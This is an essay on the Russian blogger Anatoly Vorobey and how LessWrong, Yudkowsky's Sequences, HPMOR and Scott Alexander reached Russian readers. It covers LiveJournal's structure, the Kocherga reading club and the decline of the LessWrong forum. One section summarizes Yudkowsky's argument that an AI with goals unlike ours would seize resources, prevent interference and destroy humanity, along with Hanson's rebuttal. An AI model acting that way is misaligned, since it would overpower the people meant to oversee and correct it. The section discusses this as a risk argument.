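# Anatoly Vorobey on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander for Russian readers

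## Who Vorobey is and what he was introducing

Anatoly Vorobey is a programmer who blogs in Russian under the name avva on LiveJournal, which was for years a main venue for public discussion in Russian. He also posts on Facebook and has participated in English on LessWrong, the forum on reasoning and AI that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. His writing therefore reached both the Russian-speaking public of LiveJournal and the rationalist community. That community consists of the readers and writers who gathered around LessWrong, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, and local meetups such as the one in Tel Aviv.

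He had a large audience before LessWrong existed. In February 2007 Anna G. Arutunyan, an editor at the Moscow News, interviewed him for The Nation's *In Russia's Blogosphere, Anything Goes* and described him as one of LiveJournal's best-read bloggers, writing in both Russian and English. He had also worked on the LiveJournal team, where he helped build memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in the spare memory of many machines so that a website doesn't have to query its databases for every page. LiveJournal's founder, Brad Fitzpatrick, wrote a first version that was too slow, and Vorobey rewrote it in C, a faster language. In *Distributed Caching with Memcached*, Fitzpatrick thanked him and reported that the cache served about 92 percent of LiveJournal's lookups. Many other large sites, including Wikipedia, adopted the program.

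Language was one of avva's subjects. Languagehat's English-language blog post *The Old, Sad Song* quoted a quatrain by an emigrant poet about Russian changing in the speakers' absence. Languagehat had found it through avva, who had found it in a third person's journal. Avva had then written a second entry objecting that the poem's "one-sixth" of the earth's surface, an old phrase for the Soviet Union, was a considerable overestimate. Vorobey's English comments on LessWrong are similarly varied. In one he corrected another user's account of Euclid's fifth postulate, and in another he quoted a historian of Homer.

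### How a LiveJournal blog reached its readers

A LiveJournal account was both a diary and a reading list. Users followed people by adding them as "friends", and the friends' posts appeared together on one page. The link could run one way, so thousands of people could befriend a blogger who had never heard of them. Comments were threaded, with each reply beneath the remark it answered, so several arguments could go on side by side under a post and its author could join any of them. Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, lists the threads and the friends list among the service's features. Russian users commented heavily. Koltsova, Koltcov and Nikolenko, in *Communities of co-commenting in the Russian LiveJournal and their topical coherence*, collected 17,386 posts by the top 2,000 bloggers and more than 520,000 comments, or about thirty per post.

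"Best-read" was a rough judgment. Russian users called a blogger with at least a thousand friends a *tysyachnik*, from the Russian for "thousand". Global Voices, which reports on blogs around the world, described the status as "cool in some cases and dubious in others", since bloggers could inflate their numbers. Rankings also differed, with LiveJournal placing the writer Evgeny Grishkovetz third, while the search engine Yandex placed him twelfth by readers and 106th by a measure of "authority" that also counted links and comments.

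The gap between the accounts with the most friends and those with the fewest was much larger than any such error. Global Voices' *Russia* (2011) summarized a programmer's analysis of the Russian-speaking part of the service, which estimated that it had around 170,000 active users. Only 55 bloggers had more than 10,000 friends, and 60 percent of accounts had no friends.

Vorobey thought this medium was unusual because its users were so densely connected. He told The Nation that even a Russian user without a thousand friends read fifty to sixty people on average, more than an American user did, and that hundreds of thousands of people were doing it. Every subscription joins one reader to one blogger, so if the average user reads 55 journals, the average journal within the network has 55 readers. A *tysyachnik* then had at least eighteen times the average audience, and each of those readers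 could pass a link on to their own readers. The fifty-to-sixty figure is an insider's estimate, and it fits the later count only if a minority of journals had nearly all the readers, which the 2011 analysis suggests they did.

A recommendation could also spread beyond the circle it started in. *Public Discourse in the Russian Blogosphere* (Etling, Alexanyan and colleagues, 2010) used the links among more than five million blogs to identify a "discussion core" of over 11,000, most of them on LiveJournal. The core contained political, cultural and regional groupings, and the regional ones included bloggers in Israel. The political blogs linked across lines of disagreement more than those the team had studied in the United States and Iran. This result covers only political blogs, but it suggests that people there read outside their own camp.

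Russian LiveJournal suited a blogger with scattered interests, and a link to a long English essay on probability was not out of place there. The literary scholar Roman Leibov, whose journal started the Russian fashion for LiveJournal in early 2001, made eighteen entries on his first day. They included a pun, a dream, a poem by Pushkin and an extract from an encyclopedia, according to Eugene Gorny's history, which Lialina (2004) circulated in *Russian LiveJournal*. Internet professionals were the first to join. Dragileva (2009), in *The Story of Livejournal*, likewise traced the service from a tool of the intellectual elite to a mass medium.

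### LessWrong and the Sequences

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006 about systematic errors in human judgment and what people can do about them. The blog's other main writer was Yudkowsky, who had no university degree and worked at a small AI institute he had co-founded in 2000. He posted almost daily for about two years, then moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, in early 2009. Any registered user could write there, and readers voted posts and comments up or down, giving each author a running score called karma.

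The essays became known as the Sequences because they come in ordered series, each building on the one before. They cover reasoning, science, ethics, quantum physics and AI, and Yudkowsky's institute published them in 2015 as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. A typical early piece discusses whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says yes, meaning vibrations in the air, and another says no, meaning that nobody hears anything. Both expect a tape recorder left in the forest to pick up the same thing, so they disagree only about the word "sound". Yudkowsky's general rule is that a belief should give its holder specific expectations, and that a belief which rules nothing out is useless.

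Much of the rest applies Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability that Yudkowsky had explained in an earlier online tutorial using the example of a medical test. Suppose that 1 percent of women who come for routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who do not. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Yudkowsky reported that most doctors guess 70 to 80 percent.

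It is easiest to count heads. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 test positive as well. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are real:

80 / 1,030 ≈ 7.8 percent

The doctors go wrong by forgetting how rare the disease was to begin with. The same calculation can be done with odds, which are 1 to 99 before the test. A positive result is about 8.3 times (80 / 9.6) as likely with cancer as without it, so the odds become 8.3 to 99. A second positive test would multiply them by 8.3 again and bring the probability to about 41 percent, provided that the two tests' errors are independent, which in medicine they often are not.

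A negative result also changes the probability. About 8,970 of the women test negative, and 20 of them have cancer, so for a woman in this group the probability falls from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. The average of the probabilities after a positive and a negative result, weighted by how often each result occurs, is exactly the original 1 percent. Yudkowsky drew from this the rule that nobody can honestly expect, before looking, that the evidence will on balance strengthen what they already believe. If finding something would raise their confidence, failing to find it has to lower it.

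The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but applying it to everyday belief is more open to question. A screening program has counted its false alarms, while a person weighing a political claim or a forecast about technology has to estimate the numbers by feel. Yudkowsky answered that people who reason without numbers are still weighing evidence, only less visibly, and that the theorem shows them which way they should adjust their beliefs. That is a fair defense of the direction of an update, but a weaker defense of its size.

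### The novel and the other blog

Many people came to the Sequences through fiction. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a 122-chapter novel that Yudkowsky published in installments between 2010 and 2015 and that volunteers translated into Russian. In it, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at the school of magic with a scientific education and starts running experiments. Some chapters teach a result from psychology. In an early one, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule and asks her to find it by proposing other triples. She tries only triples that fit her guess, hears "yes" each time, and gets the rule wrong. The rule was that the numbers must be in rising order, and to discover that she needed to try a triple she expected to fail. One of the Sequences makes the same point with the same experiment.

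Because the story came out in installments, readers met on LessWrong to work out what would happen next. Vorobey joined them, and in a comment on a late chapter he wondered why the villain had not asked Harry about hidden allies.

Scott Alexander, who writes under a pseudonym, was one of the most popular writers on LessWrong before he moved mainly to his own site, Slate Star Codex, which he started in 2013. He wrote there about psychiatry, medical statistics, politics and much else, with more jokes than Yudkowsky and more patience for the other side. His essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is a fair example of his method. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Each also pollutes the water, which costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all their earnings. A filter costs $300 a month. If every owner installs one, they all make $700. If one owner then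 switches his filter off, he makes $999 and the others make $699, so each of them has the same reason to switch theirs off, which would push earnings back toward zero. No owner has to be wicked or stupid for this to happen. Alexander found the same structure in arms races, scientific publishing and the competition to build AI.

In June 2020 Alexander took the blog down because a *New York Times* reporter was preparing an article that would give his full name. He returned in January 2021 with a successor, Astral Codex Ten.

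A Russian blogger's recommendation on LiveJournal reached a different public in 2010 than in 2017. When HPMOR began in 2010, LiveJournal was still the center of Russian online discussion. Slate Star Codex came later, as readers were drifting to Facebook and its Russian rivals. *The life and death of the Russian blog*, from the Berlin research center ZOiS, recounts how LiveJournal moved its servers to Russia in April 2017 and many well-known writers left.

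### Yudkowsky's argument about AI

Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning partly because he thought people were reasoning badly about AI. He argues that intelligence and goals are separate, so a system can be very good at achieving any goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a system whose goals differ from ours would have reason to acquire resources and prevent interference. If it were also much more capable than people, we could not stop it, and it would be likely to destroy us, even without malice, by putting the world to its own use. He also holds that developers don't know how to give a system the goals they intend, because they train it by rewarding behavior and cannot choose the goals it develops, and that a failure with a system that powerful would leave no chance to try again. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, now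 called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the conclusion most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments should therefore agree to stop its development everywhere.

Each step has its critics, and Hanson was one of the first. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated the matter at length on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI able to improve its own design might get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations that spread among competitors, so no one system would get far enough ahead to take over. On Hanson's view, people would encounter flawed systems while they could still correct them, whereas on Yudkowsky's they might not recover from the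 first serious failure. Hanson cared as much as Yudkowsky did about bias and evidence, but the debate did not persuade him.

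## How he presented the rationalists in Russian, and how readers answered

Searches in Russian and English turned up no LiveJournal or Facebook post by Vorobey about LessWrong, Yudkowsky, Alexander or AI risk, though he may have written some. His English comments on LessWrong don't give his view of AI risk. According to Languagehat's *Missing Text*, he sometimes described the more recondite posts on his Russian blog as "unlikely to be of interest to anyone".

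Russian readers could also find the same writing through other routes. Members of a reading club at Kocherga, a rationalist meeting place in Moscow, kept detailed notes on what they read and where they disagreed. They had chosen to study this writing, so their objections are a poor guide to how thousands of LiveJournal subscribers would have reacted to a link. But they do show how the ideas were received in Russian by people inclined to like them.

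### The Russian site and the novel

The Sequences are available in Russian at lesswrong.ru. *Lesswrong In Russian*, an entry on LessWrong's wiki by Deku-shrub and Matyukhin, mentions the site and a couple of regular Russian meetup groups. The site's forum also has a Russian version of at least one of Alexander's essays, so a reader could discover his writing there without having heard of Slate Star Codex.

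Yudkowsky wrote the novel to promote the rationalist community and the skills he taught on LessWrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He meant it for people who would not go looking for essays on probability. The novel is 660,000 words long, which is a lot to read in a foreign language. According to Fanlore's article of the same name, it has been at least partly translated into fifteen languages. Russian readers also crowdfunded a printed edition.

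Some readers argued with the novel. Konstantin Tokmakov, who comments on LessWrong in English, wrote a critical note about a "magical chromosome" for the Russian counterpart of TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices. He apparently meant the novel's theory of how children inherit magic, and he still didn't understand how it was supposed to produce wizards.

Yudkowsky had set out to teach people to reason, but some of his readers at Kocherga seem to have come away admiring the villain, Professor Quirrell, who is the cleverest man in the book and despises almost everyone. The club once discussed whether it would be good if Quirrell ruled the world. Some people thought it would, and didn't mind if he killed a lot of idiots. Kocherga's *Карта и территория* ("Map and Territory") described the discussion and said that these people had made rationality their highest value, which it called a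 broken belief.

Another of the novel's ideas is "heroic responsibility", the view that you are responsible for how things turn out, even after you report a problem to someone in charge. It came up in December 2021, when the club read Nate Soares's essays on guilt. A speaker in Kocherga's *Эссе с LessWrong* ("Essays from LessWrong") said that a person who accepts this idea but has no way of being gentle with himself risks sinking into apathy. The speaker guessed that Soares had taken heroic responsibility seriously and then needed a way to look at a world full of existential risks without breaking down.

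### Yudkowsky at the reading club

The members' disagreements are the most useful part of the club's notes. The notes begin with a standing request that members write down what they would now do differently, what was still unclear, what they disagreed with, and anything new and valuable.

Readers mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's rule that a belief should tell you what to expect. One added that a pupil can do very well at a physics olympiad, a competition for gifted students, without understanding how physics relates to the world. The pupil's beliefs produce expectations, but only about what the examiners will accept.

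Readers liked "Bayesian Judo" less. In this essay Yudkowsky recalls a dinner party at which a man told him that AI was impossible because only God can make a soul. Yudkowsky asked whether building an AI would then prove the man's religion false. The man backed away from his claim and eventually suggested that they agree to disagree. Yudkowsky replied that they couldn't, because the mathematician Robert Aumann had proved that two rationalists never can.

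Aumann's theorem requires more than that. The two people must start from the same prior probabilities and update them correctly on whatever they learn. Each must also know the other's current estimate, know that the other knows theirs, and so on. If all these conditions hold, their estimates must be equal. Two strangers at a dinner party are far from meeting them. Kocherga's members left the conditions out when they wrote the theorem down, much as Yudkowsky had at the table.

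One member identified the same weakness by different reasoning, writing that the man was plainly not persuaded and that it was a victory over an infant in any case. This reader asked what use the technique is if the other person doesn't want to work on his beliefs. Others answered that Yudkowsky's questions help people put their beliefs into words, and that the technique is called "judo" because the man ended up arguing with himself. That would have benefited him if he kept arguing with himself at home. The essay ends with a woman telling Yudkowsky that it was beautiful, which suggests that the exchange impressed a listener but doesn't show whether it helped the man.

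They also doubted Yudkowsky's reading of other people's motives. He describes a pagan woman at a conference who proudly told an absurd creation story without trying to sound convincing. He concluded that she didn't literally believe it and was cheering for her side. One club member was unwilling to say that she was knowingly playing a part and enjoying it. The notes also include, in the original English, a long reply to Yudkowsky by the programmer Eric Raymond, a neopagan who had done the same sort of thing himself. Raymond agreed that she wasn't trying to convert anyone, but thought she was showing the religious people in the room an exaggerated version of their own beliefs, so that they would ask what grounds they had for keeping those beliefs if they found her story absurd.

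Yudkowsky's essay on religion argues that people once took scripture as fact, and that the idea of religion as a separate realm which evidence can't touch is a recent retreat. Club members responded with examples more familiar to them. They mentioned Orthodox Christianity, in which, as they put it, God may treat people as he pleases, and Jewish dietary law, which observant Jews still take literally. One reader was puzzled by a passing joke about rabbits that chew the cud. Someone explained that it comes from Leviticus, which forbids eating the hare because it chews the cud but has no cloven hoof, and that rabbits don't actually chew the cud.

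### Alexander at the reading club

In August 2020 the club read Alexander's "In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization" (2014). In it, Alexander answers Arthur Chu, a *Jeopardy!* champion who thought LessWrong's scruples led to defeat. Chu held that in a real war you use every weapon you have, and that whether a weapon is good or bad depends only on who is using it.

Alexander replied with an account of how people stop fighting. A strong ruler can make them stop, as Thomas Hobbes argued. Without a ruler, they can return good treatment for good and bad for bad, or one side can hold back first with no guarantee that the other will follow. Alexander calls this last option divine grace. Catholics and Protestants agree not to kill each other, and later not to slander each other. Each truce makes the next one easier, and eventually decent people don't lie about their opponents. Anyone who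 lies for a good cause uses up the trust built by these truces. Alexander adds that liberals who kept to such rules have tended to win.

Readers at Kocherga questioned Alexander's use of history. They asked whether chivalry between enemies was still relevant, given that there had been none in the Second World War, and suggested that his list of liberal victories stopped at that war and left out the later growth of the right. Both points bear on whether restraint wins in general or only when the other side is restrained too. If it wins only when both sides are restrained, Chu could accept all of Alexander's examples and say that they come from gentler times. The club's questions don't refute Alexander's second argument, which doesn't depend on winning. He compares a community to a garden, where the gardener's problem is the weeds inside, not the wild land beyond the fence. On that view, a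 movement that wins by lying has spoiled what it was defending.

Twelve days later the members scrutinized rationality in the same way. They reasoned that rationality means looking critically at your own beliefs and is itself a system of beliefs, so unconditional praise of it prevents the critical examination that rationality requires. They paired an essay by Yudkowsky on the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand with Alexander's "The Cowpox of Doubt" (2014). Yudkowsky observes that Rand admired those who surpass the old masters but never acknowledged anyone who had surpassed her, and he tells his own readers to study science, not only him.

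Alexander criticizes the habit of explaining why rationality matters by pointing at homeopaths and people who think the moon landings were faked. Their mistakes are easy to see, so a reader who practices on them learns that irrationality is obvious, that it happens to other people, and that the right response to a wrong belief is to ignore it. Alexander compares this to a vaccination, with the easy examples making the reader immune to self-doubt. The club followed up his source for the comparison. A child who has been given feeble arguments for smoking and asked what is wrong with them will have answers ready when a friend offers the same arguments. Unfortunately, this works just as well against the truth. A movement whose supporters argue badly teaches its opponents to stop listening, even when someone later makes a good argument.

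A year later came "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons" (2017), Alexander's defense of reasoned debate against the claim that facts don't change minds. He lists what a proper debate requires:

- two people who have met in order to have it, and not a monologue with comments
- a willingness on both sides, at least in principle, to change their minds
- ordinary politeness, and no scoring of points
- a clear subject that both try to stick to

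Most so-called debate has none of this, so its failure doesn't show that logic can't persuade people. Alexander then divides methods of persuasion into symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone, and asymmetric ones, which work better for whoever is right. Violence and film are symmetric, since fascists punch as hard as anti-fascists and a tobacco company can make as moving a film as a health ministry. If the good side wins with symmetric weapons, it has been lucky. Alexander also imagines a psychotherapist whose patient thinks that he, the patient, is the psychotherapist. Arguing about who should take the pill settles nothing, but if both take it, only the one who is ill needs to change.

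The club made its best objections here. Someone asked what happens if the pill destroys part of the brain, in which case the doctor is sacrificing himself. The comparison assumes that open debate does no harm to the person who is right, but members had noticed elsewhere in the discussion that the more respected side can lose standing by agreeing to take part. Another reader pointed out that "Brexit is bad" is not a fact and can't be derived from facts alone. A third thought that facts are a symmetric weapon too, if an audience can't tell Carl Sagan's account of the scientific method from "reality transurfing", a Russian New Age teaching. The reply was that the asymmetry lies in how people decide what counts as a fact, and that Alexander wants people to stop throwing facts at each other. But one member reported knowing circles where "scientists say" counts against a claim.

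Some members also thought he had drawn the boundary too tightly. They argued that people change their minds by reading articles, which doesn't count as debate under his criteria, and that rhetoric can make someone willing to think about a subject. A recommendation from a trusted blogger would be another such method.

### Who needs a translation?

People on LessWrong have disagreed about whether translating this material is worth the effort. In *Open Thread, February 15-28, 2013*, a user who wanted to start a rationalist community in Slovakia expected a Slovak site to have at least ten times as many readers, because reading a foreign language is a significant inconvenience. A member who had translated the Sequences into Slovak later said the result was nothing. People had shared the translation on social networks, but the few Slovaks who came to a meetup had all found the community online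 and hadn't read the translation. The translator warned that the number of people who can debate AI safety but have trouble reading English may be very small, possibly zero.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to recruit, but counting people at meetups would miss anyone who read the essays in Slovak, learned from them and stayed at home. Another member answered that even people with good English may prefer their own language when they are not working, and that they may be most open to a new subject then.

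The Moscow notes support that answer. Kocherga's members linked essay after essay to its Russian text on lesswrong.ru, but they also pasted in Raymond's English and followed Alexander's links to English blogs. At least some of them could have managed without a translation but used one anyway, perhaps because a group discussion goes better with a shared text in the language of the discussion. A more awkward case comes from LessWrong, where a Russian reader criticized an AI developer for promising only a two-week pause in some of its training. The English described two weeks that had already passed. The reader, though able to argue about AI safety in English, had relied on a careless machine translation into Russian, which most naturally read as a pause just beginning.

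The translator's warning was about AI safety, and AI was a small part of what the club discussed. The outline of a lecture on Yudkowsky's book, given at Kocherga in February 2022, is mostly about biases and how to resist them. AI comes up only at the end, with the problem of getting human knowledge into a machine and a warning that it is naive to expect AI to turn up and put everything in order. Readers like these could get a lot from the Sequences in Russian without joining a debate on AI.

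A Russian summary on a popular blog serves a different purpose from a translation. Many of the blog's readers may know English well but have never heard of Yudkowsky or Alexander, and a few paragraphs with a link would be enough to send them to the original. The Slovak experience is little guide to these readers, because a translation that nobody recommends starts without the audience a blogger already has.

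One of the essays the club read warns that when a conclusion is many steps from what listeners already believe, they not only fail to follow it but also think the speaker is arrogant or mad. Yudkowsky's argument that AI could kill everyone has many steps. A short post that gives only the conclusion could make readers less willing to hear the full argument, as Alexander feared bad arguments would.

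## His part in LessWrong and his criticism of the forum

Vorobey hosted LessWrong meetups in Tel Aviv in 2014 and 2015. On the site, he commented on fiction, mathematics and, eventually, why so many people had stopped writing there.

### The Tel Aviv meetups

Tel Aviv had no regular LessWrong meetings in April 2012, according to *Tel Aviv, Israel* (2012), an unsigned notice whose writer promised to sit in a café for two hours whether or not anyone else came. In *Tel Aviv, Israel Meetup*, Gal Hochberg announced a revival of the meetings, with a guest from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organization that teaches reasoning skills. The local group, LessWrong Israel, says its regular meetings began around 2013 and lists Slate Star Codex among its themes.

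By April 2014 Vorobey was one of the contacts for the LessWrong meetup in Israel, and by July he was its host. The group met at Google's offices. The plan for 10 July, according to *Israel Less Wrong Meetup* (2014), was to tell stories about their social lives, ask for advice, and then discuss how to spread LessWrong in Israel. By May 2015 the group was meeting every two weeks, alternating lectures with board game evenings.

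Vorobey also announced a talk for 28 April 2015 on how modern mathematics differs from that of the 19th century. *Tel Aviv Meetup* (2015) lists him among several people giving short talks on 23 June. He was to report on papers about the philosopher John Taurek's 1977 challenge to people who judge actions by their consequences.

### Taurek's challenge

In "Should the Numbers Count?", Taurek imagines that you own a drug and six strangers will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think you should obviously save the five, but Taurek thought you could toss a coin to decide whom to save.

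Taurek argued from David's point of view. If David owned the drug, he could take it himself without wronging the other five. A friend who owned it could also give it to him. But if five deaths were simply a worse outcome than one, and people had a duty to prevent the worse outcome, Taurek didn't see how liking David could excuse the friend. He concluded that there was no such duty, even for a stranger, who could flip a coin to give all six the same chance.

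The argument depends on the view that losses to different people do not add up. None of the five would lose more than one life. In the same way, a thousand people's mild headaches do not add up to one person's migraine. Taurek thought that a rescuer should care about what each person stands to lose, and that there is no total to care about beyond that.

Tossing the coin saves three people on average (half of five plus half of one), while giving the drug to the five saves all five for certain. Taurek would toss it even if there were a million people on the other side, which many readers find impossible to accept. Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that David's case shows only that people may favor themselves and those they love. That permission doesn't extend to a stranger, so the number of people saved can still count in his decision.

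Later philosophers, among them Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, found a way to favor the larger group without adding anything up. Suppose there is one person on each side, so tossing a coin is fair. Then a second person joins one side. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, she can fairly complain that her presence has made no difference, although her life matters as much as anyone's. This argument works when everyone stands to lose about the same, but it doesn't show that a great many small harms can outweigh one death.

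People around LessWrong often assume that harms to different people can be added up. In a well-known 2007 essay, Yudkowsky asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, and he thought the specks were worse. Effective altruists, whose movement overlaps with LessWrong and tries to do the most good with limited money and time, compare charities by measures such as the cost of saving a life. If Taurek is right, the totals in these calculations give no reason to choose one option over another.

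Not everyone on the site wanted to maximize a total. One member wrote in June 2015 that he preferred to help his family, friends and countrymen. Another mostly agreed, but wanted whatever he spent on strangers to be spent efficiently. Favoring your family departs from maximizing much less than Taurek's view does, since you can do it and still save five strangers over one. The June notice gives Vorobey's subject but not his conclusion.

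### Quirrell and Euclid

As HPMOR neared its end, Vorobey joined other readers in guessing about the plot in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, February 2015* (2015). Professor Quirrell, the villain, had just arranged a fight at the school in which one teacher, under his control, defeated another. One reader suggested that Quirrell had been secretly strengthening particular spells to steer the result.

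Vorobey thought the whole fight was staged for Harry. Quirrell controlled when Harry would arrive and could have disposed of the defeated teacher himself beforehand, so he needed a battle only if he wanted Harry to see it. On this theory, Quirrell wanted Harry to use up his hidden help, which included a pupil under an invisibility cloak.

He then looked for a hole in Quirrell's plan. Quirrell had made Harry promise not to call for help, in the language of snakes, in which the speaker cannot lie. But the promise didn't cover help already on its way. Vorobey thought it "still just about possible" that another pupil, Cedric Diggory, had traveled back in time and was following them under a second cloak. Another reader complained that people were treating their pet theories as confirmed, though Vorobey had labeled his as a long shot.

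Vorobey was less gentle about the geometry in Nate Soares's *Mental Context for Model Theory*. Soares wanted to show how a familiar word can bring in unstated assumptions. His example was Euclid's fifth postulate, which he took to mean that parallel lines do not intersect, and he added that mathematicians had eventually built consistent systems in which they do. Vorobey answered, "This is bad and you should feel bad", adapting a joke from the cartoon *Futurama*, and asked what Soares imagined the definition of parallel lines was.

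Parallel lines are lines in a plane that never meet. This is true by definition in every geometry, so it needs no postulate. Euclid's postulate concerns a line that crosses two others. If the inner angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines will meet on that side when extended (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Fifth postulate*). Suppose the crossing points are one meter apart, and one line leaves at 90 degrees while the other leans toward it at 89. The angles add up to 179 degrees, so the lines must meet, about 57 meters away (tan 89° ≈ 57.3). Without the postulate, they might never meet.

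Scientific American's *Chasing the Parallel Postulate* gives a simpler equivalent of Euclid's fifth postulate: through a point outside a line, there is exactly one parallel to it. Euclid's other assumptions guarantee at least one parallel, and the fifth postulate rules out a second. In the geometry that János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed in the 19th century, infinitely many lines through the point never meet the original line.

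Readers voted Vorobey's comment down. One of them said Vorobey was right but wished that he "had phrased that differently", fearing that the low score would make people think the mathematics was wrong. Another replied that the votes were against the insult. Someone else defended Soares by saying that "parallel" could also mean that two lines stay the same distance apart, or that they cross a third line at equal angles. Neither definition helps Soares. Lines that stay the same distance apart plainly never meet, and Euclid proves that lines crossing a third at equal angles never meet before he uses the fifth postulate.

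Vorobey was right, but he was also commenting in a way that makes people nervous about posting. He later gave "mean or exhausting comments" as one of the reasons people stopped posting.

### Why writers left

By 2015 many of LessWrong's best-known writers were posting elsewhere. On 8 June the user diegocaleiro started a LessWrong discussion titled *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex*, which drew 153 comments. He worried that new writers had less reason to try because Slate Star Codex had taken over as the place to read and only Alexander could post there.

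Vorobey noticed where people had gone. They had moved to personal blogs, Tumblr and Facebook, and had not set up another group blog or a forum on Reddit. He inferred that they wanted a space of their own, and he listed three worries that a post on LessWrong gave its author:

- whether readers would like it, vote it down or ignore it
- whether it would look poor beside everyone else's posts, since each one makes a claim on the whole site's attention
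- whether the comments would be mean or simply exhausting to answer

At that time LessWrong had two sections, Main for polished posts and Discussion for lighter ones. Anxious writers could post in Discussion, where people expected less. So many did that Main emptied, and Discussion became the place where readers compared and judged posts. Writers then retreated to the open threads, which were single pages for short remarks. These grew until they were unpleasant to read, and writers began to have the same worries there, though less strongly.

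Only the owner posts on a personal blog, so the posts aren't compared with other people's. The owner can block a nasty commenter, and visitors may behave better because they are guests. A poor reception still hurts, but there are no downvotes to measure it.

Other people in the discussion described the first worry from experience. John Maxwell said he would start a post excitedly, but within an hour he would think of so many likely criticisms that he lost heart, saved the draft and never returned to it. Another member had received only upvotes that month, which he said was because he now took his controversial opinions to Alexander's blog, where there was no voting. But someone else thought the problem was that people were too sensitive to criticism, and several people valued the criticism. One of them pointed out that many posts, including some of the Sequences, had very good objections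 in the comments.

Vorobey thought that posting had been just as uncomfortable in LessWrong's first four or five years, when the site did well, but that people had been more excited. In his words, "the motivation lessened while the dis-motivation stayed as it was." At first the site was growing, and a new writer could feel that a post would help decide what LessWrong became. Later the regulars knew one another and could talk elsewhere. The site also had a settled hierarchy, which the public lists of top karma scores made worse, and a huge stock of old posts that nobody had read in full.

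This explains where people went better than it explains why they had lost interest, and there were other explanations for that. *LessWrong 2.0* compares the site to a booster rocket that had done its job by winning support for Yudkowsky's institute, and suggests that there was only so much to say about rationality. According to a short history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction around 2013. One early contributor denied having moved to Tumblr. She said she had run out of things that suited LessWrong, and joined Tumblr about two years later because her sister persuaded her.

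A commenter on *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview* took nearly the opposite view to Vorobey's. The commenter said the site had lost lazy, insightful, unusual people who argued with each other for fun, and that making comments gentler would not bring them back and might drive away any who remained. Both views could be true of different people, since arguments that some writers enjoy can keep others from publishing.

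The community does not seem to have shrunk along with the forum. A community survey in 2016 received 3,083 responses, about twice as many as the one in 2014, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the organizers had advertised the 2016 survey beyond LessWrong for the first time.

### A blog for everyone

Vorobey wanted to keep LessWrong as a common platform and give each user a blog on it, with an address such as vaniver.lesswrong.com. Each user would have one account for all the blogs. Readers would choose which blogs to follow and see their new posts together, or follow them from outside LessWrong by RSS, a format for subscribing to websites. Owners could ban particular users from their blogs or disallow downvotes.

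He compared this to Tumblr, but it also closely resembles LiveJournal, with its separate journals and friends page. His plan for Main had no equivalent on LiveJournal. Anyone could nominate a post from a personal blog to Main, where votes would decide its position and its score would fall with age, as on the technology site Hacker News. A separate page would work the same way for links to other rationality blogs.

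Without this fading, the most popular old posts would stay at the top. In one published version of the Hacker News formula, a post's score is (points − 1) / (age in hours + 2)^1.8. A ten-hour-old post with 41 points scores 40 / 12^1.8, or about 0.46. A two-hour-old post with 11 points scores 10 / 4^1.8, or about 0.82, so it appears above the older post.

Disallowing downvotes was probably the most contentious part of Vorobey's plan. Another member argued in the same discussion that if nobody can vote a post down, people will do less research and post more quarrels and cat pictures, which are quick to produce and always please somebody. The plan would limit the damage, because a blog full of cat pictures would bother only its own subscribers, and anything nominated to Main could still be voted up or down. It would do less for writers who want a large audience without the anxiety, because on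 Main they would again be compared with everyone.

He acknowledged that all this would take a lot of programming. In 2015 there was no obvious person to do it, and other members were complaining that it was very hard to get even small changes made to the site.

### What the relaunch adopted

Two years later, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* introduced Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who worked on the project full-time, and Matthew Graves, who helped part-time. The team wanted modern software and effective moderation, and opened a public test version in September 2017. By January 2018 the site had personal blogs, a Frontpage and a smaller Curated section, as *1/9/2018 Update* (2018) describes.

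| Vorobey's proposal in 2015 | The site after the relaunch |
|---|---|
| A blog for every user on one platform | Adopted, though without separate web addresses |
| Owners can ban users | Adopted for authors with enough karma, who can also delete comments |
| Owners can disallow downvotes | Not adopted |
| Readers choose whom to follow | Partly adopted: readers can subscribe to authors, but the site still centers on a shared front page |
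| Anyone can nominate posts to Main, and votes rank them | Partly adopted: moderators choose what goes on the Frontpage, then votes and age affect the order |
| A separate page for outside links | Partly adopted: users post links among the ordinary posts |

Graves posts as Vaniver, the name in Vorobey's sample address, so he may well have seen the proposal. There is no evidence that the team took its ideas from it. One developer said that he already wanted authors to moderate their own posts before the team first talked to Yudkowsky about the relaunch. Another gave a reason much like Vorobey's, that many people seemed to prefer talking in spaces that they or someone they trusted controlled. Others also raised the idea of collecting links. A commenter on *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* thought the site should have done this from the start, and that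 it had lost Robin Hanson by insisting on original posts.

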